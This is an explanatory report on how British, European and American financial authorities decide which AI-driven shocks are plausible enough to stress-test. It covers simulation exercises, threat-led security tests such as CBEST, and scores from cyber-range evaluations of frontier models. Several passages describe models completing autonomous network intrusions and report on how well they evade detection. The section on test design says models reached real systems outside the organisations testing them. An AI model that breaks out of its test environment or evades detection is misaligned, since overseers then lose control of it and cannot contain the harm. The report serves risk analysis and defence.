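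Britain has held exercises for its whole financial sector for years, and the scenarios show how the plausibility boundary has moved. The 2018 exercise simulated a "prolonged and broad cyber attack", according to the Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise* (2019), and 29 of the most important firms took part (Markets Media, 2019). By 2022 the exercise lasted two days and involved 50 regulated firms, according to the Bank of England's *SIMEX 22* (2022). In the 2024 scenario, an infrastructure failure was so serious that the whole sector had to shut down and restart. Regulation Tomorrow's *SIMEX 24* (2024) notes that the programme includes scenarios from the National Risk Register, so the government's judgement of what is plausible influences the sector's.

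In October 2026 the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together financial firms and the authorities, simulated disruption at a global cloud computing provider (Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) gives a short account). An ordinary fault can cause such a disruption without any jump in AI capability. On October 20, a power failure at Google Cloud interrupted services at British banks, as Euronews' *Power outage hits Google Cloud services disrupting UK banks* (2026) reported. The organisers did not have to persuade anyone that the event was possible, and many of the lessons would also apply to a disruption caused by an AI-driven attack. Unlike a power failure, however, such an attack could adapt as engineers tried to repair the damage.

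The exercise scheduled for December 2026 is more directly about AI. Business Quarter describes it as a test of how the financial authorities would coordinate their response to several frontier AI incidents at once. The authorities can justify the AI capability the scenario assumes without predicting a jump. In a May 2026 statement, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury judged that current models could already do more in cybersecurity than a skilled practitioner, and do it faster and more cheaply. On that view, the gain has already happened, and the remaining uncertainty is about who can access the models, how they use them and how much damage results.

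One argument for including several incidents at once is that firms share technology. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) quotes Andrew Bailey, head of the Bank of England and the international Financial Stability Board, calling for firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control AI agents, and that common technologies and providers are making financial firms more interconnected.

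As in the payment example, an attack that works on one bank may work on nearly all of them if they run the same software. A sponsor who thinks several simultaneous incidents are far-fetched may be assuming, without noticing, that incidents at different banks are independent.

### Whether exercises improve foresight and preparation

Admirers of wargames often quote Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War. He recalled that the Naval War College had rehearsed the war with Japan so often that nothing surprised him except the kamikaze attacks. This is one commander's memory, years later, of games that Americans eventually won. The exception matters for AI planning because it was a tactic that the players had not thought an opponent would use.

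Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong ran a better test in *Role thinking* (2011). They gave participants disguised descriptions of nine real conflicts and asked them to choose what had happened from a short list of possible decisions. Guessing would have been right 28 percent of the time. Naval postgraduate students who thought carefully about each side's position were right 31 percent of the time, and undergraduates who did the same were right 33 percent. When groups of novices acted out the conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones 60 percent of the time.

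That is a large improvement, and it came from the interaction, since thinking about the roles alone hardly helped. Green and Armstrong had long promoted the method, so independent replications would be welcome. Their test also gave participants the list of possible outcomes. In an AI exercise, the designers have to write that list and may leave out the outcome they most need. The result is good evidence that exercises can help predict how banks, regulators and attackers will react to one another, but not that exercises can predict a new capability.

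Evidence on preparation is more plentiful but weaker. A 2017 review of health emergency exercises by Elena Skryabina and colleagues found that participants usually felt more knowledgeable and confident afterwards, and that exercises exposed gaps in plans. Few studies had measured whether organisations then did better in a real emergency. Organisers' own statements have the same weakness. After Quantum Dawn VIII, a cyber exercise run by the American trade association SIFMA, SIFMA's president said in a statement published by Mondo Visione that the exercise had "demonstrated the sector's confidence in its ability to respond". Confidence is useful in a crisis, but it does not show how well the sector would respond.

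Exercises have a stronger record of finding failures of coordination. In a recent British exercise, about 120 leaders from finance, government and defence faced a scenario with falsified satellite navigation signals, several damaged undersea cables and an attack on a cable landing station. YAC News' *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026) reports that many plans firms had made on their own failed once the simulated attack began. Firms understood their own weaknesses but were less sure which ones they shared with competitors. Two banks may each have a sound backup plan that depends on the same provider, and neither can discover the problem by testing its plan alone. The FCA has since asked firms to check whether their backups would still work if others switched to the same provider at once.

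The firms also wanted more certainty about the threats before spending more on defences, but no exercise could provide it. If an outcome never occurred in 43 independent games, one could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it would occur in less than about 7 percent of similar games. Even this figure would apply only to the game, with its rules and its players, and not to how often the outcome would occur in the world. An annual exercise with one scenario gives a single result, which the organisers have largely chosen in advance.

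People who have played through a scenario may come away thinking it is likely. John Carroll (1978) asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning the upcoming American presidential election. Each group then rated the victory it had imagined as more likely than the other group did, although neither had learned anything new.

Experts, too, can judge a scenario more likely when it includes a cause. In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported asking 115 professional forecasters and planners about the following year. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations at 0.14 percent on average. Another group put the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations at 0.47 percent, more than three times as high, even though an invasion and a break together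 cannot be more likely than a break alone. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to believe. Exercise designers also supply causes through injects, and each inject can make the events that follow easier to believe.

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching a disease. Those who read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and low energy, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who read about vague symptoms that were hard to picture, such as a malfunctioning nervous system, thought they were less likely to. An exercise about criminals using AI to empty bank accounts may therefore make that event seem too likely, while one about AI that transforms scientific research may leave participants more sceptical.

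Organisers can check for both effects with little effort. Before and after the exercise, they can privately ask each participant to estimate the chance that payments will stop for a day, from any cause, within the next two years. Suppose the average rises from 2 to 8 percent. If participants learned that five banks share a backup provider, part of the rise may be justified. If they learned only how the story felt, a planner should keep the 2 percent estimate. Asking a similar group who did not take part would also help, especially if they first read a plain list of the facts that came out in the exercise.

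## Red-team exercises and threat-led security tests

A red team finds out whether an attack works by trying it, rather than having an umpire decide, as in a tabletop exercise. Some red teams attack a system, such as a bank's network or an AI model, while others attack a plan by looking for assumptions that would ruin it if they were wrong. Both kinds ask what an adversary could do, but they draw the plausibility boundary in different places.

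Testers who attacked the payment network from the earlier example would try to take a bank's payment software offline. Their skill, time and legal permission would set the boundary. A team attacking the plan would list its assumptions: that banks can install a fix within ten days, that attackers learn of the flaw only when the supplier publishes the fix, and that no criminal has the strongest AI models. They would then ask what an adversary would have to do to make each assumption false. The team can consider an AI model that nobody has built yet, but it can't show that an attack using that model would succeed.

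A committee can attack a plan with little effort by running a premortem, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007. Participants assume that the plan has already failed and write down why. Because imagining an event can change how likely it seems, a premortem is better for finding causes than for estimating their probability. Many committees appoint a devil's advocate instead, but this may not be enough. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that groups produced more and better solutions after hearing someone who really disagreed than after hearing someone assigned to disagree. A committee that is about to exclude an AI shock should therefore hear from someone who thinks the shock is likely.

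### How a threat-led test works

Since 2014, British financial regulators have used a programme called CBEST to run controlled attacks on important banks and other financial firms. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* divides each test into four phases:

1. **Scope (about 6 weeks).** The regulator names the services that matter most, such as payments. A small control group at the bank proposes the systems behind them, and the two sides agree what the testers should try to do, such as stopping a service or altering its data.
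2. **Intelligence (about 10 weeks).** An independent company studies who might attack the bank and what they could learn about it. It then writes fictional scenarios based on real attacks.
3. **Attack (about 14 weeks).** A second company carries out the scenarios, normally on the bank's live systems. Only the control group knows about the test, so the bank's security staff have to respond as they would to a real intruder. The control group can stop the test if it threatens to cause damage.
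4. **Repair (about 4 weeks).** The bank completes a plan to fix the weaknesses, and the regulator supervises the work.

With delays and overlaps, the whole process usually takes 9 to 12 months.

In CBEST, the intelligence company mostly decides which scenarios are plausible. The guide tells it to focus on "what is probable rather than theoretically possible", so CBEST treats plausibility as likelihood. Severity also counts. At the programme's launch, Andrew Gracie of the Bank of England said the tests should use the attacks with the most potential to harm financial stability, "combining probability and impact" (quoted in Private Banker International). Evidence from real attacks makes it harder for a bank's managers to dismiss a scenario as fanciful and easier to justify the cost of repairs.

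The tests keep finding ordinary weaknesses. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that the 2025 results again showed poor control of user identities and slow or incomplete installation of fixes. A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* counted 469 successful tactics in 13 tests, or about 36 per test. As in the payment example, AI could be dangerous just by making known methods faster and cheaper.

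The European Central Bank's framework, TIBER-EU, dates from 2018 and follows the same basic design. Since January 2025, EU law has required the financial firms that authorities select as most important to take a threat-led test at least every three years. The detailed rules call for at least three scenarios and allow one to be based on an anticipated future threat instead of current intelligence. A tester could use that scenario for an AI capability jump without having to show that any criminal has the capability yet.

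### What the tested bank can keep out

Testers can find only the weaknesses that the test's scope lets them reach. The bank proposes which systems to test, and it has an interest in a good result. The CBEST guide therefore tells testing companies to report any bank that tries to exclude vulnerable systems, warn its security staff or press them to soften their findings. Even an honest bank may overlook a system that it doesn't realise is important.

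The law and the risk of damage also limit these tests. Real attackers may have months to prepare and can ignore laws that testers must obey. The bank compensates for this by giving the intelligence company inside information that an outsider would struggle to get. According to the guide, physical attacks and attacks that flood a service with traffic may still fall outside a test. Testers may also stop once they could destroy data. They can then show that an attacker could get that far, but not how long the bank would need to recover. A planner who needs the recovery time must get it from a separate exercise or a trial restoration of the system.

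### When the intelligence is out of date

CBEST relies on past attacks, which is a weakness when attackers' abilities improve suddenly. Suppose a bank had started a test at the beginning of December 2025. On the guide's indicative timetable, the intelligence company would have finished in late March 2026, and the testers would have used its scenarios until the end of June. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The intelligence company can update the testers during the attack phase, but it might have to wait much longer for evidence that criminals were using such a model.

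Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England is updating CBEST to reflect attackers' changing capabilities. In July, the trade association UK Finance (2026) said the Bank was considering AI scenarios for CBEST and a related programme, STAR-FS, with an emphasis on shorter response times and simultaneous disruption at several firms.

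CBEST can easily include shorter response times, because testers can attack faster. Simultaneous disruption is harder to include, since each test covers one firm. Testers could attack several banks in the same week, but that would risk causing the disruption regulators want to prevent. Comparing the results of separate tests to find weaknesses the banks share would be safer.

The more important change would be for threat intelligence to include evidence of what AI models can do, as well as evidence about criminals. If a model can already break into realistic networks in a laboratory, testers could imitate an attacker who has that model, even if nobody has yet caught a criminal using it.

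### When the state defines the attacker

Nuclear regulators already specify an attacker's abilities in advance. A design basis threat describes the attackers that a site must be able to defeat, including their weapons, skills and help from insiders. The American rule describes the threats in general terms, including violent assaults, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks, but the details are secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages mock assaults at each power plant at least once every three years to test whether the guards can repel them.

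The boundary depends partly on who is responsible for stopping a threat. American rules do not require nuclear plants to defend themselves against an enemy state. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its security rule in 2007, less than six years after September 11, it left out attacks by aircraft. Such attacks were clearly plausible, but the commission reasoned that other parts of the government were responsible for stopping them.

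Financial regulators could write a similar description for AI. Every large bank might have to withstand an attacker who runs 100 copies of a model that can break into a well-defended office network within six hours. The government would take the lead against stronger attackers. Banks would no longer need to argue about which criminals had such a model, and all testers would work to the same standard.

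A state can still set the boundary badly. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal agencies, reviewed how the commission had revised its design basis threat after September 11. The commission's staff had changed some of their proposals after the nuclear industry objected. The auditors said this made the changes appear to reflect what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against, instead of what terrorists might do. The revision was also slow. The commission ordered some extra security measures in early 2002 but did not issue the new design basis threat until April 2003, 19 months after the attacks. A design basis threat for AI would need to be revised much faster.

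### Testing the models themselves

AI developers and government institutes test models' hacking ability directly. The simplest tests are puzzles in which a model must find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a flaw. On the AI Security Institute's expert-level puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, compared with 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4, according to gentic.news. A harder test is the cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must complete a whole attack without human help.

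| Cyber range | Model | Successful runs | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended company network) | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | Later in 2026 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Later in 2026 |
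| Zero Energy (company network with stronger security) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | December 1, 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | December 1, 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December 1, 2026 |

The figures for the newer Mythos come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It reports three successes for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, while gentic.news reports two. Each version of Mythos had only ten runs, so the difference between them could easily be chance. All-or-nothing scoring may also have exaggerated the improvement. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, three successes in ten would imply about 96 percent reliability per step, and six in ten about 98 percent.

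The Zero Energy results are much clearer. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike in The Last Ones, the designers did not plant a way in. The models found routes that nobody had intended. Bailey (2026) told Parliament in July that success in simulations alone did not show that models could reliably attack well-defended real targets, but warned against assuming that such limits would last. Less than five months later, two models had beaten a much better defended simulation every time.

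This shows that AI can break into a hardened network without human help, so scenario designers should not exclude a scenario because it assumes that ability. It doesn't show whether an ordinary customer could use that ability, because the institute switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, which a customer would have to get around. Any delay from these safeguards may be short. The Bank of England reported in July that open-weight models might lag the best closed ones by only four to eight months. GPT-6 Astra was in use by September 2026, so criminals might be able to download a model of similar ability between January and May 2027.

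The damage is also uncertain. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the simulation had no security team watching for intruders, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. In the payment example, the attackers needed 30 successes in 100 tries. A model that did as well against real banks as it did against Zero Energy would easily exceed that, but banks, unlike the simulation, have security teams. At the price of the fastest run, 100 tries would cost $5,000.

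Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests how much those teams might matter. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on Irregular's individual tasks for simulated network attacks and for finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94 and 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At avoiding detection, it scored 52 percent, and the older model scored 51 percent. Models may therefore have become much better at breaking in without becoming better at hiding. If so, good detection would limit the damage, provided someone could respond within a few hours. CBEST can test this, because the bank's security staff don't know the attack is a test.

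### Why failure proves less than success

One successful run shows that an attack is possible under the test's conditions. A failed run may show only that the model was unlucky. Suppose a model would succeed in 5 percent of independent attempts. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60,

so a ten-run test would miss the ability 60 percent of the time. A criminal who made 100 attempts would have a better than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Even after ten failures out of ten, a planner could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the true success rate was below about 26 percent. Twelve successes out of twelve, by contrast, imply a rate of at least 78 percent.

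These calculations allow only for chance, but a model may also fail because the testers gave it poor instructions or tools. In 2024 Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand of Project Zero, Google's security research team, gave existing language models better tools and up to 20 attempts at each task in a test of finding software flaws. In one category, the best score rose from 5 to 100 percent. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026) reports that firms using AI for defence have found that results also depend on the "harness", the tools, workflows and controls around the model. Criminals can also improve their harnesses without waiting for a new model.

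Two tests of GPT-6 Astra show the risk of generalising from failure. Irregular found that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but it solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The targets were different, so both findings can be correct. But a planner who read only Irregular's report might have concluded that strong security was enough to rule out the whole scenario.

A success can also mislead if the test uses well-known flaws. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The lower score better indicates how the model would do against flaws it has not seen. It is still high enough to worry a bank that runs hundreds of programs, because an attacker may need only one of them to be vulnerable.

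OpenAI's safety rules allow for the weakness of negative results. A model reaches the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached this level. This approach puts the burden of proof on anyone who says a model is safe. Scenario designers could adopt the same rule for sufficiently harmful shocks, and exclude one only if they have a better reason than a few failed attempts.

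People who design these tests can also misjudge what is plausible. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute's experts spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to hold for some time. In other tests during 2026, models reached real systems outside the organisations testing them. The designers, who knew far more about AI than most banks' risk committees do, had prepared to measure the models' capabilities but wrongly assumed the models could use them only inside the test. Before any test begins, someone should therefore look for flaws in its plan, starting with the assumption that nothing can get out.

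## Which AI shocks central banks plan for, and how the list changed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find hidden flaws in computer systems faster than any human. The company considered it too dangerous for public release and offered it only to selected organisations. MPA's *Bank of England to stress test AI risk to UK's financial system* reports that Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned Wall Street executives to a crisis meeting. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, said the model could be "a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said everyone knew the location and size of the Strait of Hormuz, whereas the AI threat was an "unknown unknown".

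Central banks had listed AI-driven cyberattacks as a risk a year earlier, so "unknown unknown" was an exaggeration. But they had not expected such a capable model so soon. Comparing their plans from before and after the announcement shows which parts of the shock they had considered plausible.

### What was on the list before Mythos

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, named four ways in which AI could cause trouble. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to Parliament from the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, lists them:

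- Banks and insurers could rely on AI for their most important decisions.
- AI could play a larger part in financial markets.
- Companies that provide AI services to the industry could suffer a breakdown.
- AI could make outside cyberattacks more dangerous.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, took a similar view. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* covered how to track financial firms' own use of AI. Bailey (2025), who also chairs the board, presented it to G20 finance ministers that October, along with other reports.

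Three of the Bank's four concerns were also about the industry's own use of AI. Mythos made the other one urgent. Data on adoption could not have given much warning, because a bank that used no AI was just as exposed to attackers who used it. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the FCA, however, financial firms had already rated cybersecurity as the greatest systemic risk connected with AI.

In autumn 2025, a taskforce of firms and authorities published two "severe but plausible" cyber scenarios in which attackers used new AI technologies. This put an AI-driven attack inside the plausibility boundary about six months before Mythos, but only in a library of scenarios that firms could use in their own tests. The Bank of England left AI out of its main test of operational disruption. The 2026 edition began in April with a scenario about disruption at a cloud computing provider and other suppliers,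 according to the Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*.

In October 2025 the committee also warned that the prices of AI-related assets could fall sharply, and in December it published an analysis of that risk. Early in 2026, software shares fell because investors feared that AI would ruin software companies' business models. On March 5, Bloomberg Law's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) reported that the Bank planned to war-game an AI shock that destroyed large numbers of jobs and businesses. Officials would then consider whether to add the resulting loan defaults to their stress tests of banks.

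In a report dated January 20, 2026 (UK Parliament, *AI in financial services*, 2025), Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a "wait-and-see" approach and called for AI-specific stress tests. Breeden rejected the accusation in her letter, which described scenario analysis, simulations of AI trading, and work to include AI in cyber tests.

Breeden signed the letter on April 1, before Mythos was announced, so it is evidence of what the Bank already intended to do. Readers could easily have mistaken the Bank's plans for a response to the new model, because Parliament published the letter on April 16, when Mythos was in the news, and Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) appeared the same day.

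On the day Breeden signed, the Bank also published the committee's latest assessment. Members had concluded that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the system. They added in the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets. The committee was right about the speed, but its warning concerned firms' adoption of AI rather than attackers' abilities.

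### How Mythos moved the bar

The authorities reacted quickly. The Financial Stability Board received a briefing on Mythos, and the ECB met banks and set an October 31 deadline for the banks' plans. In May the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury called frontier models a "step-change in capability" in their joint statement on cybersecurity. In July the Bank of England devoted a chapter of its Financial Stability Report to frontier AI and acknowledged that progress had been faster than many experts expected.

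The report's most useful evidence is about repairs rather than attacks. By May 22, Anthropic had used Mythos to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software but had reported only 1,596 of them, about 7 percent, to the people who maintain the programs. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, around 20 times its normal rate.

Each fix carries a small risk of breaking something. If a bank installs 50 fixes a month and one in a thousand causes an outage, it will have an outage about every 20 months. If the number of fixes rises twentyfold, it will have one about every month, or more often if staff have less time to test each fix. These outages can happen without a criminal, so the usual doubts about access and use do not apply.

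The committee then set out three scenarios for what might happen next:

- **Best case.** AI does not quickly gain further attacking skills, criminals do not quickly get hold of the existing ones, and firms adapt fast enough. Constant patching still strains firms and causes some outages, and firms come to depend on a few AI companies for their defence.
- **Middle case.** AI improves but still cannot reliably attack well-defended targets on its own. Large firms adapt, but smaller firms and suppliers lag behind. An attack on one shared supplier, or a precautionary shutdown there, disrupts several firms at once.
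- **Worst case.** AI improves rapidly, criminals obtain it through leaks or open-weight models, and firms adapt too slowly. The backlog of unfixed flaws grows sharply, and disruption spreads through payments, trading and settlement.

The scenarios vary how much AI improves, how easily criminals can access it and how strong defences are, which covers most of the steps from a capability jump to damage. They assume that some people will want to use AI for attacks, which seems reasonable given how often criminals already target banks. The committee also assumed a heavier patching load in all three scenarios, which moved that shock from the stress scenarios to the baseline.

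None of the three scenarios specifies a probability, how many banks are affected or how long the disruption lasts, so a bank can use them to think about its weaknesses but cannot pass or fail them. The committee did not say whether the worst case counted as "severe but plausible". It wrote that frontier AI "may move the bar" for such scenarios, and in a letter to Parliament days later, Bailey wrote that it "raises the bar". Neither specified the new bar, so a bank that had prepared for a two-day outage could not tell whether to prepare for four days or fourteen.

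The middle case has become less plausible since July. It assumes that AI cannot reliably attack well-defended targets by itself, but two OpenAI models have since beaten the hardened Zero Energy simulation every time. The assumption may still hold for a well-run bank, because its security team could intervene, whereas nobody could in the simulation. The Bank of England's November report noted growing abilities in AI agents and open-weight models, which also move the world closer to the worst case. It is still unclear how quickly firms have adapted.

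In August, Bailey (2026) wrote to the G20 as chair of the Financial Stability Board, warning that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk and undermine confidence across the financial system. He stressed resilience and asked authorities to support the safe release of AI models worldwide. The board's report ten months earlier focused on how financial firms were adopting AI, but in this letter Bailey treated the release of a new model as a possible source of financial instability.

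### When AI disappoints

The Bank of England's most detailed AI scenarios, which its staff modelled for the July report, are about investors losing faith in AI companies rather than cyberattacks. American shares fall by 45 percent over six quarters, the extra interest that companies pay to borrow rises by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar weakens. British output falls by 2.2 percentage points. About half of that fall comes from more expensive credit and 36 percent from lower share prices, so a designer who modelled only the stock market crash would miss most of the damage.

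Staff concluded that banks could cope because they had already passed tests with deeper recessions. This reasoning resembles the Federal Reserve's argument that testing for one severe recession covers many other dangers. The staff's conclusion depends partly on the assumption that government bond markets keep working. The Bank admitted that the consequences could have been more significant if those markets had come under pressure.

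The case for including this shock rests on observable prices and debts. In December 2025, analysts expected the five largest AI-focused technology companies to invest less than $600 billion in 2028, and by July 2026 they expected more than $1 trillion. These companies accounted for 3 percent of outstanding dollar-denominated investment-grade corporate debt at the end of 2025, but over 15 percent of such debt issued in the first months of 2026. The more they borrow, the more a disappointment would hurt lenders, so the July estimate of the damage may already be too low.

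AI also falls short of expectations in the Bank's current exercise with 46 institutions on private markets, where investment firms buy companies or lend to them outside the stock and bond markets. In the Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), geopolitical tensions disrupt trade and cause shortages of energy and computer hardware. AI becomes more expensive to use, companies develop new models more slowly, and productivity gains arrive later than expected. British output falls by 4 percent, technology shares fall by half, unemployment reaches 7.5 percent, and the Bank's main interest rate peaks at 7 percent.

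As in the Bank's other tests, staff chose the severity by comparing the scenario with past crises and earlier stress tests, so they did not need to estimate how likely AI was to stall.

In the scenario, software companies lose value because investors expect AI to disrupt them, even though AI is developing more slowly than expected. Both could be true, since investors might still fear what AI will do in ten years. But a slowdown should also give software companies more time to adapt, so the scenario is probably harsher on them than a fully consistent one would be. That is acceptable in a stress test, as long as nobody treats the scenario as evidence about what a capability jump would do.

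A sudden jump in AI capability would hurt private lenders differently from the recession in the exercise. If AI became able to replace expensive business software, the companies selling that software might lose far more than the 20 percent of revenue that the scenario assumes for technology companies. Meanwhile, the wider economy might grow, and loans to other industries might do well. A fund that had lent mostly to software companies could fail under these conditions even if it could survive the recession.

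### AI that works too well

The reported work on job losses comes closest to filling that gap. Statistical methods based on past data tend to exclude a surge in unemployment caused by successful AI, so the Bank deserves credit for considering one before Mythos. But the reports included no severity figures, and the economic scenario that the Bank's staff published in July was about AI failing to meet expectations. According to Breeden's letter, the broader purpose of the work was to check that the Bank's stress tests cover a wide range of plausible outcomes from AI.

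The Bank is also studying whether AI agents that trade in financial markets would all trade the same way. If many agents reacted to the same news by selling at once, they might turn a small fall into a crash. The Bank and the London centre of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, are developing Project Logos, in which language models manage investments in a simulated market. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject in November and examined how agents at different institutions might interact.

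Herding does not require a jump in AI capability, because present models could cause it if enough firms let them trade. The obstacle is adoption, since the Bank found in July that trading firms used autonomous AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance. Before anyone relies on today's models, a simulation can show whether they tend to copy one another, without waiting for market data. But researchers would have to repeat the simulation with each new generation of models, because a result for one may not hold for the next.

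AI might become the main subject of a larger exercise, the Bank of England's next system-wide scenario. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report from October, says officials were discussing AI turmoil as an option, but one source said the Bank had made no decision and another said there were other candidates. The private-markets exercise will not produce its final report until the first half of 2027, so results from an AI version could be years away.

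The firmest plan is to include a frontier AI scenario in the 2027 operational stress test. The test will examine how firms and the wider sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services, Business Quarter reported in November. A survey cited in the same article helps explain the decision, as 88 percent of responding financial firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

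The test's timetable is slow compared with AI progress. The 2026 edition began in April, and the Bank expects to publish its findings in summer 2027. If the next test also takes about 15 months, and the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, that length will have grown about eighteenfold by the time the findings are published. The findings on how banks restore their systems would probably still be useful, but any assumption about how quickly an attacker can work might be badly out of date.

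### The ECB and the Federal Reserve

In 2024 the ECB tested how 109 banks would recover from a cyberattack. In the scenario, all the banks' preventive measures failed and the attack severely damaged the databases of their core systems. All the banks answered a questionnaire, and 28 also carried out a recovery test. The published scenario did not involve AI.

The ECB's scenario assumed that the attack succeeded, so no bank could argue that its defences would stop the attackers of the day, and the arrival of Mythos did not make the scenario obsolete. Its weakness is that each bank planned its recovery separately. AI makes it more credible that attackers could hit many banks in the same week, when all of them would need the same few specialists and suppliers. A bank that could recover in two days if it were the only one hit might take much longer if it had to wait for help.

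In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Review*, the ECB was chiefly concerned that markets could fall if news about the pace and form of AI adoption disappointed investors. It judged that a fall in AI-related assets would do banks little direct harm but could hurt them through investment funds and other lenders. It also identified growing cyber threats and dependence on a small group of technology providers as operational risks.

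*Financial stability implications of AI adoption* (Weistroffer, 2026), a special feature in the same review, examines that dependence. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), its main concern is that financial firms can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks, because the same few companies supply the technology. If one bank uses a model to detect fraud and another bank uses the same model to assess loans, a fault in it could affect both. As with herding, this shock becomes more plausible as adoption spreads, whether or not AI suddenly improves.

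AI has been prominent in Federal Reserve speeches but not in the Fed's main bank stress test, whose 2026 scenario has no specified cause. In November 2025, Governor Barr worried that the United States would "lower our guardrails" too far as finance adopted AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI* (2025). A year later, in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, Barr (2026) said he was giving his fourth speech in a year devoted exclusively to AI. His speeches do not commit the Fed to a scenario, particularly since he was recently outvoted on stress testing.

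### How governments choose a range of AI futures

Planners outside finance have been more willing to vary how capable AI becomes. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. In one, AI falls short of expectations, and in another it is so capable and widely used that society is "on a knife edge". The other three cover unpredictable advanced AI, workforce disruption, and a "Wild West" of widespread misuse.

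The office justified this range by identifying five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. It combined different outcomes for each into coherent scenarios, which it did not present as predictions. A companion report concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out advanced AI threatening human existence, although many experts considered this very unlikely. Anyone who wanted to exclude the extreme case therefore had to justify doing so.

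The OECD took a simpler approach in *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026). Its four scenarios differ mainly in speed: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD considered all four plausible, based on recent trends, possible bottlenecks and expert opinion. Including both a stall and an acceleration meant it did not have to predict whether progress would be faster or slower than expected.

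Neither set estimates how much money a bank might lose, so neither can replace a financial stress test. But they show an imbalance in the central banks' work, which is clearer in the table.

| Shock | Institution | Assumed AI capability | Severity | Reason given for plausibility | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash in AI valuations | Bank of England | Falls short of hopes | US shares −45%, UK output −2.2 points | High valuations, growing debt | Tested by staff |
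| Recession with slower AI progress | Bank of England | Develops slowly | UK output −4%, technology shares −50% | Trade and energy disruption, past crises | Test under way |
| Mass job losses | Bank of England | Replaces many workers | No figure | Fears for jobs and businesses | Planned |
| Herding by AI agents | Bank of England, BIS | Trades without close supervision | No figure | Agents may react alike | Simulation planned |
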